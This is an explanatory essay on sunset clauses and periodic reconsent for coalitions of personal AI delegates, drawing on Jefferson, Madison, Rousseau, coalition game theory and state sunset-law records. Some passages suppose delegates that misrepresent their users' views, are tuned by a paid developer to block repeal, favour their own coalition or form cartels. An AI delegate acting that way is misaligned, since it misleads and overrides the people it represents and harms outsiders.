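# Sunset clauses and periodic reconsent for alliances of AI agents

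## Coalitions of AI delegates and what it means for one to expire

A sunset clause ends an arrangement on a set date, or after a set event, unless somebody renews it. Statutes and treaties sometimes contain such clauses, and they could also be used in alliances of AI agents. People may one day each have an AI agent that shops, negotiates and fills in forms for them, and it may be worthwhile for those agents to act together for years. An alliance that a person agreed to once could still be acting in their name long after their circumstances or opinions had changed. Under a sunset clause, the alliance, or that person's part in it, would end unless the person consented again. Almost nobody has written about this directly. Most of the evidence comes from human institutions such as laws, trade unions, companies and subscriptions, and applies to AI agents only by analogy.

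### Principals, delegates and coalitions

A delegate is an AI agent that acts for one person, its principal. *nanoMuse* (2026), a design for an open-source personal agent, describes such an agent as a person's "standing representative", which acts under the person's name and on their accounts while they are away. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay from the newsletter Free Systems, describes a hypothetical delegate for every citizen that would follow council meetings, claim unclaimed benefits and suggest how to vote. Delegation, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use the term in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, includes transferring authority and responsibility as well as tasks. A delegate with authority can sign agreements that its principal must then honour.

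A coalition is a lasting arrangement in which several principals' delegates act together. Suppose the delegates of 1,000 households jointly buy electricity and insurance. Each household deposits 500 dollars, for a pool of 500,000 dollars, and saves 300 dollars a year compared with buying alone. A household that no longer wants membership, perhaps because it has installed solar panels, loses 200 dollars a year by staying. Each year 8% of the members, or 80 households, leave because of moves or deaths, and new households replace them. If old and new members leave at the same rate, fewer than half of the founding households remain after nine years.

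### Three degrees of coalition

In the loosest kind of coalition, each household keeps its own delegate and its own money, and the delegates have a standing agreement to buy from the same supplier on the same day. When the agreement expires, each delegate still works for its household and can look for another supplier. Apart from orders already placed, there is little to settle.

A closer coalition pools money and powers under a shared protocol, a common set of rules that software carries out. The households have paid deposits into the pool, and the protocol can spend the money and sign contracts that bind all of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar design. When several parties sign a contract, each party's control system delivers the shared clauses to a legal module attached to each of its agents. Every module receives the version specified in the contract, so all the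 agents apply the same terms. The module remains when the agent it supervises is gone, so a household could not escape the contract by replacing its delegate with a newer model. When this kind of coalition expires, the protocol must lose its authority to spend and sign, and someone must return the 500,000 dollars in deposits.

In the closest form of coalition, a single merged agent acts for all the households, which no longer have separate delegates for this purpose. Expiry could end the merged agent's mandate or shut the agent down. Either way, 1,000 households would have no agent to buy their electricity, which gives them a practical reason to renew, whatever they think of the agent.

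A contract does not always show which degree a coalition has reached. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as one collective agent when an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming that its joint actions pursue a goal. The paper's simplest case is the actor-critic, a common design for learning systems in which one component chooses actions and another predicts how much reward they will bring. The first component's objective is to get high predictions from the second, and the second's is to predict accurately. Neither aims at the reward itself, yet the whole system behaves as if it did. By that test, delegates that are separate on paper could amount to a merged agent. Their joint behaviour might then continue after their written agreement ends, if each delegate had learned to expect the same conduct from the others.

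Merging also raises the question of whose consent counts. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) examines legal texts drafted by assemblies of AI agents. Rules on consent appear in 35 of the 40 sessions, and some require an agent's consent before anyone merges it with another, splits it or rewrites its values. None of the drafts settles whether consent given before a rewrite still binds the agent that exists afterwards. The sunset clauses discussed here rely on the consent of the people the delegates represent, who remain the same after a merger, so it is at least clear whom to ask.

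### Expiry, exit, review and emergency stops

Three other safeguards resemble expiry, and a coalition could have all of them at once. They differ most in what happens when no principal acts.

| Safeguard | What sets it off | If every principal stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A date or event fixed in advance | The coalition or the membership ends, unless the rules count silence as renewal |
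| Right to leave | One principal's decision | Everybody stays in |
| Scheduled review | A date | The coalition continues while reviewers examine it |
| Emergency stop | A sign of danger or malfunction | The coalition runs until a person or a monitoring program halts it |

Under a right to leave, the person who wants to go has to act. The household with solar panels loses 200 dollars every year until somebody in it notices the charge and acts on it. Under a sunset clause, those who want the coalition to continue have to act instead, an arrangement Thomas Jefferson once urged for all laws. An unfavourable review ends a coalition only if the reviewers have the power to end it.

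An emergency stop responds to a fault. Tomašev and his co-authors propose "algorithmic circuit breakers" that immediately cancel an agent's permissions all along the chain of delegation if its reputation score drops suddenly or a monitoring system flags suspicious behaviour. These would not stop a coalition that bought electricity competently for people who no longer wanted it to act for them. Expiry needs no fault, so it would end that coalition when its term ran out, but it is a poor defence against one that goes wrong in the second week of a five-year term.

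The term is the period for which one act of consent keeps the coalition in force, and a lapse is what happens when that consent is not renewed. A lapse can be individual, so that a household that fails to renew loses its own membership and the other 999 carry on. It can also be collective, in which case the whole coalition ends if too few households renew, and even those that did renew lose their savings. Renewal can come from a collective vote, which binds the minority, or from reconsent, in which each principal personally agrees to a further term.

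### Express and tacit consent

A person gives express consent through an act of agreement, such as signing a form or clicking a button. Others infer tacit consent when the person has not objected. A default rule determines which is enough by setting what happens to a principal who does not answer.

Suppose the household coalition writes to all 1,000 members at the end of a term. Four hundred households answer yes, 50 answer no and 550 do not reply. If membership requires express consent, 400 households remain, but if silence counts as agreement, 950 do. A sunset clause that treats silence as agreement therefore works much like a right to leave, with a reminder at the end of each term.

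Research on AI agents has begun to treat consent as something that needs renewing. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that consent cannot be static when one instruction may set off a cascade of actions involving other services and agents. It adds that agents acting for several parties need procedures for group consent, and that bystanders may be affected without being asked.

### What exists in 2026

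The nearest thing to personal delegates acting together in public is Habermolt, a website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. The paper *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the answers. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. It then writes an opinion and ranks the candidate statements that agents have proposed. A voting rule picks the winner by comparing the statements in pairs. The users may not know that the deliberation is taking place.

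Habermolt users can edit or withdraw anything their agents produced, and the platform then recalculates the result. A deliberation does not end automatically, but its creator can close it. When someone adds a new candidate statement, the platform inserts it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking, and the agent may move it later. A user's recorded position can therefore change without any action by the user or the agent. This is tacit consent on a very small scale, and it does little harm because the system produces only a statement. The agents form at most a loose coalition, since they hold no common fund and cannot bind their users to a contract.

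Results from Low and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a delegate could renew consent on its principal's behalf. The researchers measured how similar the opinions in a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means most alike. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745 on average, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and the researchers treat diversity as an imperfect sign of faithful representation. Still, the pattern is consistent with agents partly expressing their underlying model's habits instead of their users' views.

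Each week, the platform also emails users an action that its software flags as likely to misrepresent them. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (July 2026), write that getting people to come back at all was at least as hard as representing them or combining their views. They also accept that being able to predict a user's preferences does not give an agent the user's authority to act on them. Both points matter for sunset clauses, which depend on people returning to give a mandate.

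Software for limiting how long a delegate has authority is further along. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes an authorisation system in which, for example, a user lets an agent act for him for one hour. The agent can open a folder only while a valid chain of delegation leads back to a person who may see the folder and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation. After an hour the delegation expires, and the agent loses access without anyone having to revoke it. The system also allows group delegation, which is valid only if several principals approve, such as any three out of five. A sunset clause could use both features, but a coalition would need the same mechanism to cover a thousand delegates at once, and a rule about who may renew their authority.

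Time limits of this sort may also fail to cover a purchasing coalition. Tomašev and colleagues would restrict permissions to the length of the task in high-stakes fields such as healthcare, but would allow standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse. Much of a coalition's daily business would look routine, so its permissions would last as long as the agents stayed reliable, whether or not the households still wanted the service.

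A search of research preprints found no coalition of personal delegates with an expiry clause, either in operation or as a detailed proposal. The search did not cover commercial products or news reports, so one may exist there. *Anumati* (2026), a consent protocol for autonomous agents, came closest. It requires an agent that uses a service to consent again after certain events, including a new policy from the service or a change in the person behind the agent. It does so because the program that agreed to a policy may no longer be the one acting, and its successor may interpret the same words differently. However, the protocol renews consent after events rather than after a set time, and the agent gives that consent, not the person it represents. A household would not be asked to reconsider if its circumstances changed while its delegate and the policy stayed the same.

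Self-government by agents has also gone badly in at least one small trial. *Building Political Superintelligence* describes a trial in which agents were given different goals and asked to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, while they decided almost nothing of substance. The essay also points out that delegates run on the infrastructure of the companies that build the models, and that those companies can change an agent's behaviour at any time. A principal's consent may therefore still be in force after the agent they consented to has changed.

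### Why delegates would join and why leaving may be hard

Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, offers a mathematical account of how coalitions of this kind could form and last. In his model, a preprint of August 2026, players repeatedly sign and end binding agreements, and a new agreement can contain older ones. Signing needs the approval of everyone whom the agreement covers. The members then divide the surplus, which is what they jointly gain compared with the situation in which that agreement alone is missing:

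payoff to member i = payoff to i without the agreement + sᵢ × Δ

Here Δ is the surplus and sᵢ is member i's share of it. The shares are positive and add up to 1. In the household coalition, Δ is $300,000 a year, and equal shares of 1/1,000 give each household its $300. Since every share is positive, every member gains from signing whenever the surplus is positive, which is the reason to join.

Delegates won't necessarily reach an all-inclusive agreement quickly. Heitzig calculates that the players together lose (1 − δ)(V* − V) by spending one more period without one. V* is the total payoff with everyone inside, V is the present total, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the players value the next period relative to this one. If delegates can renegotiate every few seconds, δ is close to 1, so they lose almost nothing by waiting and a delegate can hold out for a larger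 share. It is not known whether such agents must eventually reach an all-inclusive agreement in the version of the model that Heitzig considers most realistic.

Once the players reach one, they never leave it, regardless of how patient they are. Heitzig recently revised the model's definition of a rational move and lists several later arguments as provisional, but he re-checked the theorems behind this result. The result depends on there being no private information, mistakes or changes in circumstances, such as a household installing solar panels. Under those conditions, an expiry date would add paperwork without any benefit.

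In the model, ending an agreement also ends every larger agreement that contains it, because one of the larger agreement's signatories no longer exists. Suppose the delegates on one street formed a bloc, which then joined the household coalition. If the street's agreement lapsed, the coalition's would end too. With sunset clauses at both levels, the larger agreement could last no longer than the shortest-lived agreement inside it.

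Heitzig compares two rules for ending an agreement. The first lets any single member end it, as a state can withdraw from most treaties, and the second requires the consent of everyone bound by the outermost agreement. He considers the first realistic between states, because no outside force can hold them to an agreement, but notes that software agents can easily bring about the second. They can place collateral in escrow, post bonds that they forfeit on leaving, or let a shared protocol carry out the agreement. Leaving then requires the others' cooperation. The 500-dollar deposits could serve this purpose if the protocol released them only with the other members' approval. The model does not cover the more familiar case in which one household leaves and the rest continue.

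Heitzig advises designers of software agents to require unanimity for termination where they can, since his results are at least as strong under that rule. His warning about agreements that are hard to leave matters more for sunset clauses. Such agreements are never traps in his model, because nothing in it changes, but he does not expect real ones to be so harmless.

Heitzig measures success by the players' total payoff, which can hide the fact that many members want to leave. Suppose half of the 1,000 households come to want out. The willing half still save 150,000 dollars a year and the unwilling half lose 100,000, so the coalition still yields 50,000 dollars overall. Heitzig assumes that members can pay one another any sum, so each willing household could pay an unwilling one 250 dollars, which would leave all 1,000 households 50 dollars ahead. Without those payments, 500 households lose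 money every year in a coalition that counts as efficient. The total also leaves out non-members. Heitzig notes that delegates could form a coalition that is efficient for themselves but a cartel from anyone else's point of view, and the members of a profitable cartel would have every reason to renew it.

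## Deciding whether a coalition should expire at all

An expiry date has no use in Heitzig's model, because nothing in the model changes. The best-known argument for expiry starts from the fact that a society's members die and others replace them. Jefferson concluded in a letter of 6 September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, that every law and constitution should end with the generation that made it. He and Madison, who replied five months later, were both writing about states, which people are born into, so only some of their arguments apply to a coalition that people choose to join.

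### From the rights of the dead to the expiry of laws

Jefferson's premise is that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and keep what it yields without owning it outright. The dead, he says, have no powers or rights over it. When a man dies, his land returns to society, whose laws may pass it to his children or his creditors. They receive it under those laws and not by natural right, so a man has no natural right to make his successors pay his debts. Otherwise, he could spend the land's income for several future generations, and the land would belong to the dead.

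Jefferson then extends the argument from one person to a whole society, whose rights, he argues, can be no more than the sum of its members' rights. He imagines a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and die together 34 years later. At 21 they may bind themselves and their land for 34 years, and at 54 for only one, because the next generation must receive the land free of debt. An heir has to pay an ancestor's debts only because his society's law requires it, and no such law governs two successive generations, which Jefferson compares to two independent nations.

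Real generations overlap, so Jefferson sets the limit at nineteen years, by which time he calculates that most of the adults alive at the time of the decision will have died.

Finally, he extends his argument from debts to laws. Government deals with persons and property. The living are masters of their own persons and hold the property for their own time, so they may govern both as they please, but only for that time. Every law therefore "naturally expires", and anyone who enforces it longer does so by force, not by right.

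This argument covers only part of what a coalition of delegates does. A household that joins today signs for itself, and Jefferson reckoned that a person of 21 may bind himself for the rest of his expected life. If the household installs solar panels two years later, it is still bound by its own agreement rather than by the dead. The argument applies to people who never signed, such as a child who comes of age in a member household, or a tenant whose landlord enrolled the flat years ago. It also has some force for newcomers, who could accept or refuse the founders' terms but had no part in writing them. For people who did sign, the case for expiry needs a different argument, which Jefferson gave in answering an objection.

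### Why a power of repeal may not be enough

The objection is that a later majority can always repeal a law, so it is as free as if the law had expired. Jefferson first replies that anyone who offers repeal as an equivalent has already admitted that the living have the right. He then denies that repeal is equivalent, though it might be under a government in which the will of the majority always prevailed fairly and without impediment. In practice, "the people cannot assemble themselves", their representation is unequal and defective, and every proposal runs into checks. Factions take over the public councils, bribery corrupts them, and personal interests lead representatives to neglect the interests of the people they serve.

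These obstacles make it harder to pass anything, including a repeal, so they protect a permanent law from its opponents. If the law has a sunset clause, its supporters have to overcome the same obstacles to renew it.

Obstacles to repeal also affect what we can infer from an old law's survival. Thomas Paine, in a passage that *Thomas Paine versus Edmund Burke, Part 4* quotes, held that such a law draws its force from the consent of the living, because "the non-repealing passes for consent". But if Jefferson is right about the obstacles, a majority may be unable to repeal a law it opposes, so the law's survival is poor evidence that anybody agrees with it.

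### Repeal through delegates

AI delegates could remove some of Jefferson's obstacles, such as the difficulty of assembling people, because they could poll 1,000 households in minutes. But somebody still has to start the poll, and the rules may leave that to the coalition. Members may also not know that others agree with them. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1752), explains how a usurper can rule people who far outnumber his supporters by preventing open communication, so that his opponents never learn how many they are. A shared protocol that carries every message between delegates could unintentionally have the same effect, and 600 households might want to end the coalition while each believes that it is alone.

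In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Samuel Kercheval (1816)*, Jefferson calls collecting the people's voice "the real difficulty". In large districts few people attend a meeting, and those who do may misreport what the rest think. He wanted to divide counties into wards small enough for every citizen to attend in person. The head of each ward would take a yes or no vote from its members and send the count upwards. Delegates could easily do the counting, but a delegate that votes from memory leaves out the person Jefferson wanted to attend. Low and Duys also found it hard to get people to come back at all.

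One delegate per household would make representation equal. That representation could still be defective if a thousand delegates' votes partly reflected the habits of one underlying model, as the Habermolt results suggest.

How far checks obstruct repeal depends on the coalition's rules. Requiring a simple majority makes repeal slightly harder, but requiring unanimity for termination, as Heitzig advises, would make it extremely hard. If each of the 1,000 households independently had a 99% chance of agreeing to end the coalition, all of them would agree about once in 23,000 attempts.

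Factions and bribery could take unfamiliar forms. If one company's model runs 600 of the delegates, a single update could change 600 votes without any delegates conspiring. A coalition might also bribe the company instead of the agents. If it paid the company ten dollars a year for each of the 600 households those delegates represent, the company would receive $6,000 a year and have a reason to build delegates that oppose repeal.

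The personal interests of representatives are the hardest obstacle to rule out, because the delegates who would end the coalition belong to it. Madison raised the same difficulty in *Federalist No. 49* (1788) about conventions to correct breaches of a constitution. The influence that had won men seats in the legislature would also win them seats in the convention, where they would judge their own conduct. *Federalist No. 50*, by Hamilton or Madison, gives an example. Pennsylvania's Council of Censors met in 1783 and 1784 to determine whether the state's legislature and executive had violated the state constitution. Its most active members had served in those branches during the years under review. Two had been vice-presidents of the state and one had been speaker of the assembly. The council split into two fixed parties that opposed each other on every question, however trivial, and its decisions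 had no visible effect on what the government did.

The essay concedes that a single experiment in a heated time may not be conclusive. It adds that barring former officials would not have helped much, because their replacements would have come from the same parties. Bringing in new delegates to judge a coalition could fail for a similar reason if they ran on the same model as the old ones. It is unknown whether an AI delegate would favour its own coalition, and this would probably depend on how its developer trained it.

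Jefferson's argument therefore gets stronger as a coalition becomes tighter. Under a loose standing agreement, a household hardly needs repeal because it can tell its own delegate to buy elsewhere, whereas a citizen cannot opt out of a law. If the households have paid deposits into a pool, they may need the protocol's cooperation to leave. If their delegates merged into a single agent, the households would have no separate delegate to propose repeal, count the votes or find another supplier, so the agent whose mandate was in question would have to do all of this.

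Factions or interested representatives who control the renewal vote can renew a coalition as easily as they could have blocked its repeal. Expiry therefore helps only if renewal requires something they cannot supply themselves, such as a personal answer from each household.

### Madison's objections

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, dated 4 February 1790, Madison called the idea a great one but "not in all respects compatible with the course of human affairs". He divided a society's acts into constitutions, laws containing promises that the legislature cannot take back, and ordinary laws, and he raised objections in each case.

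He thought that constitutions revised so often would lose the reverence that comes with age. He had already explained in the *Federalist* why this mattered. People hold an opinion more firmly when they think many others share it, and more firmly still when others have held it for a long time. Frequent appeals to the people weaken this support, because each one implies some defect in the government. A state needs the support because it must also govern people who would gain by disobeying. The household coalition has less need of reverence because it keeps its members by saving them 300 dollars a year. But its bargaining power depends on its size, so a household that expects others to leave has a reason to leave too. If every household has to guess what the rest will do on the renewal date, a coalition that most of them wanted to keep could break up.

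Madison also feared that periodic revision would create new factions. That fear applies to a voluntary coalition too, perhaps more strongly. Any bloc whose votes are needed for renewal can demand better terms, and Heitzig's patient delegates lose almost nothing by holding out.

Madison also worried about an interregnum, the gap between one government expiring and people agreeing on a new one. A country has no other government to turn to, but a household whose coalition lapses can buy electricity from someone else if it still has its own delegate. Households that rely on a merged agent instead are closer to the situation Madison feared. A coalition could reduce the danger by keeping narrow caretaker powers after it lapses.

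For public debts and similar promises, Madison rejected Jefferson's premise as well as its consequences. He argued that if the earth naturally belongs to the living, they are entitled to it only in its natural state. Earlier generations improved it, and people who enjoy those improvements owe something in return. Some debts, such as those for repelling a conquest, benefit people not yet born, and nineteen years may be too short to repay them. His rule was that the debts the dead leave to the living should not exceed the benefits they leave them. He added that few of the burdens nations had inherited would pass even this test.

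The rule works well for coalitions. Suppose the founding households borrow 300,000 dollars for a shared battery that will last fifteen years. Leaving interest aside, repayment costs each of the 1,000 households 20 dollars a year. If the battery saves a household 50 dollars a year, a newcomer who takes on a share of the debt is 30 dollars ahead and has no grievance. If it saves only 10, the newcomer is paying for the founders' mistake. Nobody would have lent the money under a five-year sunset clause that also cancelled the debt.

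Madison's main concern about letting ordinary laws expire was property. He argued that unless the legislature renewed them before each deadline, most property rights would disappear, and people who wanted the old distribution back would fight those who wanted a new one. The mere possibility would lower the value of property, more so as the deadline approached. It would also discourage steady work and favour shrewd people over the rest. A coalition's expiry would not erase property rights, because the legal system would remain in force, so the households would still own their 500-dollar deposits. But Madison's points about value and shrewdness still apply. A supplier asked for a ten-year price by a coalition that may end in two years will charge for the risk, and households with attentive delegates would prepare for the deadline while others forgot it.

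Madison also argued that the obstacles Jefferson cited, which can stop a majority from repealing a bad law, can equally stop it from re-enacting a good one. Jefferson's case for expiry therefore assumes that keeping an unwanted law is worse than losing a useful one, and Madison's case against it assumes the opposite.

### Consent by birth and consent by joining

The only solution Madison saw was to accept that people tacitly assent to established laws when they do not dissent. He suspected that no society could do without tacit assent. A majority may bind a minority only because everybody has agreed to majority rule, and people born later never took part in that agreement. Without tacit assent, whenever new members came of age, either everyone would have to agree to every law again or each new member would have to expressly accept majority rule.

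This objection depends on people being born into a state. A coalition can ask each new household to sign, and it must do so anyway to connect the household's accounts. Express consent, which Madison thought impractical for a nation, is therefore routine for a coalition. Tacit consent, his fallback, is also weaker than he supposed. Hume had argued that it counts only where a person thinks the matter depends on his choice, and that people who believe they owe allegiance by birth don't think they have a choice. A household that has forgotten its membership is in a similar position, so its silence is weak evidence of what it wants.

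Hume had a separate argument for continuity. If human generations succeeded one another all at once, like silkworms and butterflies, each could choose its own government. But because people are born and die every hour, he thought newcomers must largely conform to established institutions or there would be no stability. A coalition can let each membership expire separately, which a state cannot easily do with its laws. If each household's term ran from the day it joined, a few would come up for renewal every week, and the memberships would never all lapse on the same day. This works less well for whatever the members cannot divide, such as the battery or the mandate of a merged agent.

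### Rousseau's two questions

A generation before Jefferson's letter, Rousseau described a form of periodic reconsent in which nothing lapses automatically. In *How to Check the Usurpations of Government*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he treats rulers as officers whom the people may dismiss at will. He observes that rulers can prevent assemblies in the name of public order and then treat the resulting silence as support. He gives the example of the decemvirs of ancient Rome, who were elected for one year, kept for a second, and then tried to hold on to power by forbidding the popular assemblies to meet.

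Rousseau's remedy is a periodic assembly that needs no formal summons, so a ruler who stops it openly declares himself a lawbreaker. It opens with separate votes on two questions that nobody may suppress. The people vote first on whether to keep the present form of government, then on whether to leave the administration with those currently in charge.

A coalition of delegates could copy both features. If the protocol fixed the date of the vote, nobody would have to call it. Separate votes on whether to keep buying together and whether to keep the present agent would help a household that values its savings but distrusts the latest version of the software. In a single yes-or-no vote, that household would have to accept the agent or give up the 300 dollars.

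Rousseau's scheme is closer to a scheduled review than to a sunset clause, since the existing government stays until the people decide otherwise. By 1816 Jefferson was asking for something similar. He still maintained that the dead have no rights, but he now wanted Virginia's constitution to provide a "solemn opportunity" to revise it every nineteen or twenty years. He also said that people had better bear with moderate imperfections. A scheduled vote of this kind avoids Madison's interregnum, but its weakness is that the coalition continues if nobody votes.

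### Temporary commitments and long deals

A similar disagreement about advanced AI has appeared at Forethought, a research organisation. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), William MacAskill worries that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, could enforce commitments indefinitely. The permanent laws Jefferson opposed needed living people to enforce them. MacAskill proposes that all major new laws and institutions include a clause requiring reauthorisation after a set period, such as 20 years or a set amount of computation. He quotes Jefferson's letter in support, but says he has not examined the essay's proposals deeply.

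MacAskill's main example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and after five years started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. MacAskill writes that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. If so, an expiry date can make an agreement possible, because a cautious party risks less by signing. Intelsat is a single success, however, and it ended in a permanent arrangement. MacAskill finds temporary commitments most attractive where people do not yet know what the right decision is, as with the rights of AI systems or the use of resources in space.

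Fin Moorhouse argues in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) that some valuable agreements have to be made early and have to last. They work like insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from signing a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards.

He illustrates this with the United States and China. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser will keep 1. Moorhouse assumes that each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so that going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The utility of r units is then log₁₀ r, and the gamble is worth

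½ × log₁₀ 10,000 + ½ × log₁₀ 1 = ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2

A guaranteed 100 units also has a utility of 2, since log₁₀ 100 = 2. Each power should therefore accept any guarantee above 100 units in place of the gamble. An even split gives each 5,000. Guaranteeing both powers 100 units uses 200 of the 10,000, which leaves 9,800 to divide.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the powers' utility is logarithmic. If they valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, and neither would gain from an even split. The more the parties fear ending up with almost nothing, the more a lasting agreement is worth to them.

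The surplus shrinks as the parties learn who is ahead. If p is one side's chance of winning, it equals

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

The surplus from a deal is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 when either side has a 90% chance of winning, and 879 when either has a 99% chance. If two powers are evenly matched now, but in a year one or the other, with equal likelihood, will have a 90% chance of winning, they can expect to lose more than a third of the surplus by waiting until then to make a deal.

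Expiry can cause the same loss after the parties have signed. If an even split expires when one power has a 95% chance of winning, gambling is worth about 6,310 units to that power, so it will refuse to renew at 5,000. Moorhouse recognises this problem with fixed terms, and adds that the parties might race for a stronger position before the deadline. But he also likes that a time limit makes a deal more modest and limits the damage if either side has misjudged it.

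Insurance shows the effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the 1,000 households insure one another against a chronic illness that will strike 100 of them and cost each affected household 5,000 dollars a year. Cover costs every household 500 dollars a year. If the arrangement expires after the first year, the 900 healthy households know they don't have the illness and can decline to renew. The other 100 then each face the full 5,000 dollars a year they had wanted to insure against. An unrestricted right to leave would do the same harm.

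MacAskill and Moorhouse are concerned with different kinds of ignorance. A contract that binds a household whatever happens can protect it when it doesn't know whether it will fall ill, but would prolong a mistake if the household came to see the coalition's rules as unwise or stopped trusting the agent. Moorhouse similarly distinguishes regretting the outcome of a fair bet, which is no reason to cancel it, from realising later that one's reasoning was poor given what one could have known at the time. For cases of poor reasoning, he suggests that parties agree in advance to let a future AI model void a badly conceived deal. He also suggests capping what anyone may stake, at perhaps 10% of their claim on future resources. He accepts that neither safeguard is foolproof.

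A coalition can treat the two kinds of ignorance separately. Its authority to make new agreements could expire every few years, while the insurance it had already sold stayed in force until it had paid the claims. That would also satisfy Madison's demand that people who benefit from an earlier promise help keep it.

### When expiry is worth its cost

Whether a sunset clause is worth having depends mainly on how hard repeal is, how fast the principals or their agents change, and how much the coalition gains from long obligations. A rough calculation for the year after a term ends shows how these interact:

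gain from expiry = q × (r − m) × H

cost of expiry = (1 − q) × f × B + K

Let q be the chance that by the end of the term the members would be better off without the coalition. If they would be, r is the chance that it would survive under a power of repeal, m is the chance that it would win renewal, and H is the harm it would do in a year. If the members still benefit, f is the chance that the coalition lapses by accident and B is what they would lose in a year. K covers the expense of asking everyone and the value of any long contracts that expiry rules out.

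The figures in this example are invented. The household coalition saves its members 300,000 dollars a year while it suits them, but would cost them 200,000 if all 1,000 were in the position of the household with solar panels. The other values are q = 20%, r = 90%, m = 30%, f = 5% and K = 5,000 dollars.

| Case | Gain from expiry | Cost of expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Figures as above | $24,000 | $17,000 |
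| Easier repeal: r falls to 50% | $8,000 | $17,000 |
| Slower change: q falls to 10% | $12,000 | $18,500 |
| Expiry also costs a $10,000 discount on a long supply contract | $24,000 | $27,000 |

Expiry is worthwhile with the original figures, but any one of the three changes is enough to make it not worthwhile. The chance q has to include changes in the agents as well as in the people. Households may stay much the same for ten years while the company behind their delegates replaces the model every few months, and the households may not want the new version to act for them. Expiry also gains nothing if an unwanted coalition can get renewed as easily as it could have blocked repeal, since r − m is then zero. No coalition of delegates has a record from which to estimate any of these chances, so the estimates have to come from institutions that have used expiry dates, such as legislatures and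 treaty bodies.

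## What happened to laws and treaties that had to be renewed

Governments have put expiry dates on agencies, surveillance powers and treaties, and some American states ask voters at set intervals whether to reconsider the state constitution. When an arrangement comes up for review, the people responsible may renew it routinely, renew it with changes that critics won because of the deadline, or let it lapse. The records show what they decided and, in some cases, whether anyone seriously considered ending the arrangement.

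### State agencies with an end date

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. Under such a law, a state agency closes on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep it, and officials review its work beforehand. By 1982, 36 states had adopted some version of a sunset law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Sunset Commission* (2011).

The most detailed early count comes from Common Cause, a citizens' group that had campaigned for the laws. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) reports its survey of the officials who ran the reviews. The states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies since 1976. They had closed almost one in five, changed one in three and kept fewer than half with little or no change.

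Going by those figures, expiry forced legislatures to make a decision about many agencies. But some agencies had stopped working before anybody reviewed them. In Mississippi, only one of the sixteen agencies due for review in 1980 was still functioning. Because the number of closures includes agencies that were already inactive, it overstates how often a legislature gave up something that was still in use.

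Legislators can also vote on renewals without deliberating much. In 1977 the Alabama House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, which is less than a minute for each, and it did the same in 1978. A household whose delegate had joined 200 coalitions would be in a similar position if they all came up for renewal in the same week.

The reviews probably did more by changing agencies than by closing them. In a third of the states, officials had seen agencies improve their practices before a review. In 1979, the *Miami Herald* reported that Florida's medical board was failing to discipline irresponsible doctors. A sunset review confirmed the problem, and the legislature tightened the procedures. This was renewal with amendments, although the newspaper's report might have led to the same reform without a sunset deadline.

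The median review took 500 hours of staff time, and the average review cost nearly $12,000. If that average held for all 1,500 reviews, the states spent about $18 million, or roughly $60,000 for each agency they closed. This is a rough estimate because only seventeen states supplied cost figures.

Few members of the public attended the hearings. In 70% of the states, the average hearing drew 25 people or fewer, and a third of the officials said they heard only from members of the licensed professions. When legislators rejected a reviewer's recommendation, it was usually because a professional association had pressured them. Jefferson had argued that factions could block the repeal of a bad law. In these reviews, factions could also help to renew a bad agency, because often nobody else attended the hearings.

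By 1990, 12 of the 36 states had stopped using the reviews. In a study quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Richard Kearney attributed this to the money and time the reviews took, lobbying, low citizen participation and disappointment that so few agencies had closed. But he thought the reviews had produced many useful changes, which he considered more important than the closures.

South Carolina's record shows why a state might give up sunset reviews. Over 20 years, its auditors carried out 117 reviews and recommended ending 15 programmes or agencies, but only two minor agencies eventually closed. The Center for Effective Government writes that the state judged the audits too expensive for so few closures.

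Texas kept its review system and got more results from it. Between 1978 and 2009 the state abolished 58 agencies and merged another 12, for estimated savings of nearly $784 million. Those figures come from the commission that runs the reviews. It has an interest in its own survival, and the legislature nearly abolished it in 1993.

The threat of expiry can also fade with repetition. *Sunrises without Sunsets*, a 1995 article by McKinley, describes how this happened with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator that Congress created in 1974 with a four-year authorisation. When it came up for renewal in 1978, one senator called it "the most messed-up agency in the Government, bar none", and another considered a bill to abolish it. Congress renewed it almost unchanged. At the next renewal, in 1982, hardly anyone discussed closing the commission, which used the occasion to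 divide jurisdiction with a rival regulator.

Congress did close the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had set airline fares and routes for about 40 years, but McKinley points out that the closure did not result from a periodic review. Congress had decided in 1978 to deregulate the airlines and set an end date for the board as part of that plan.

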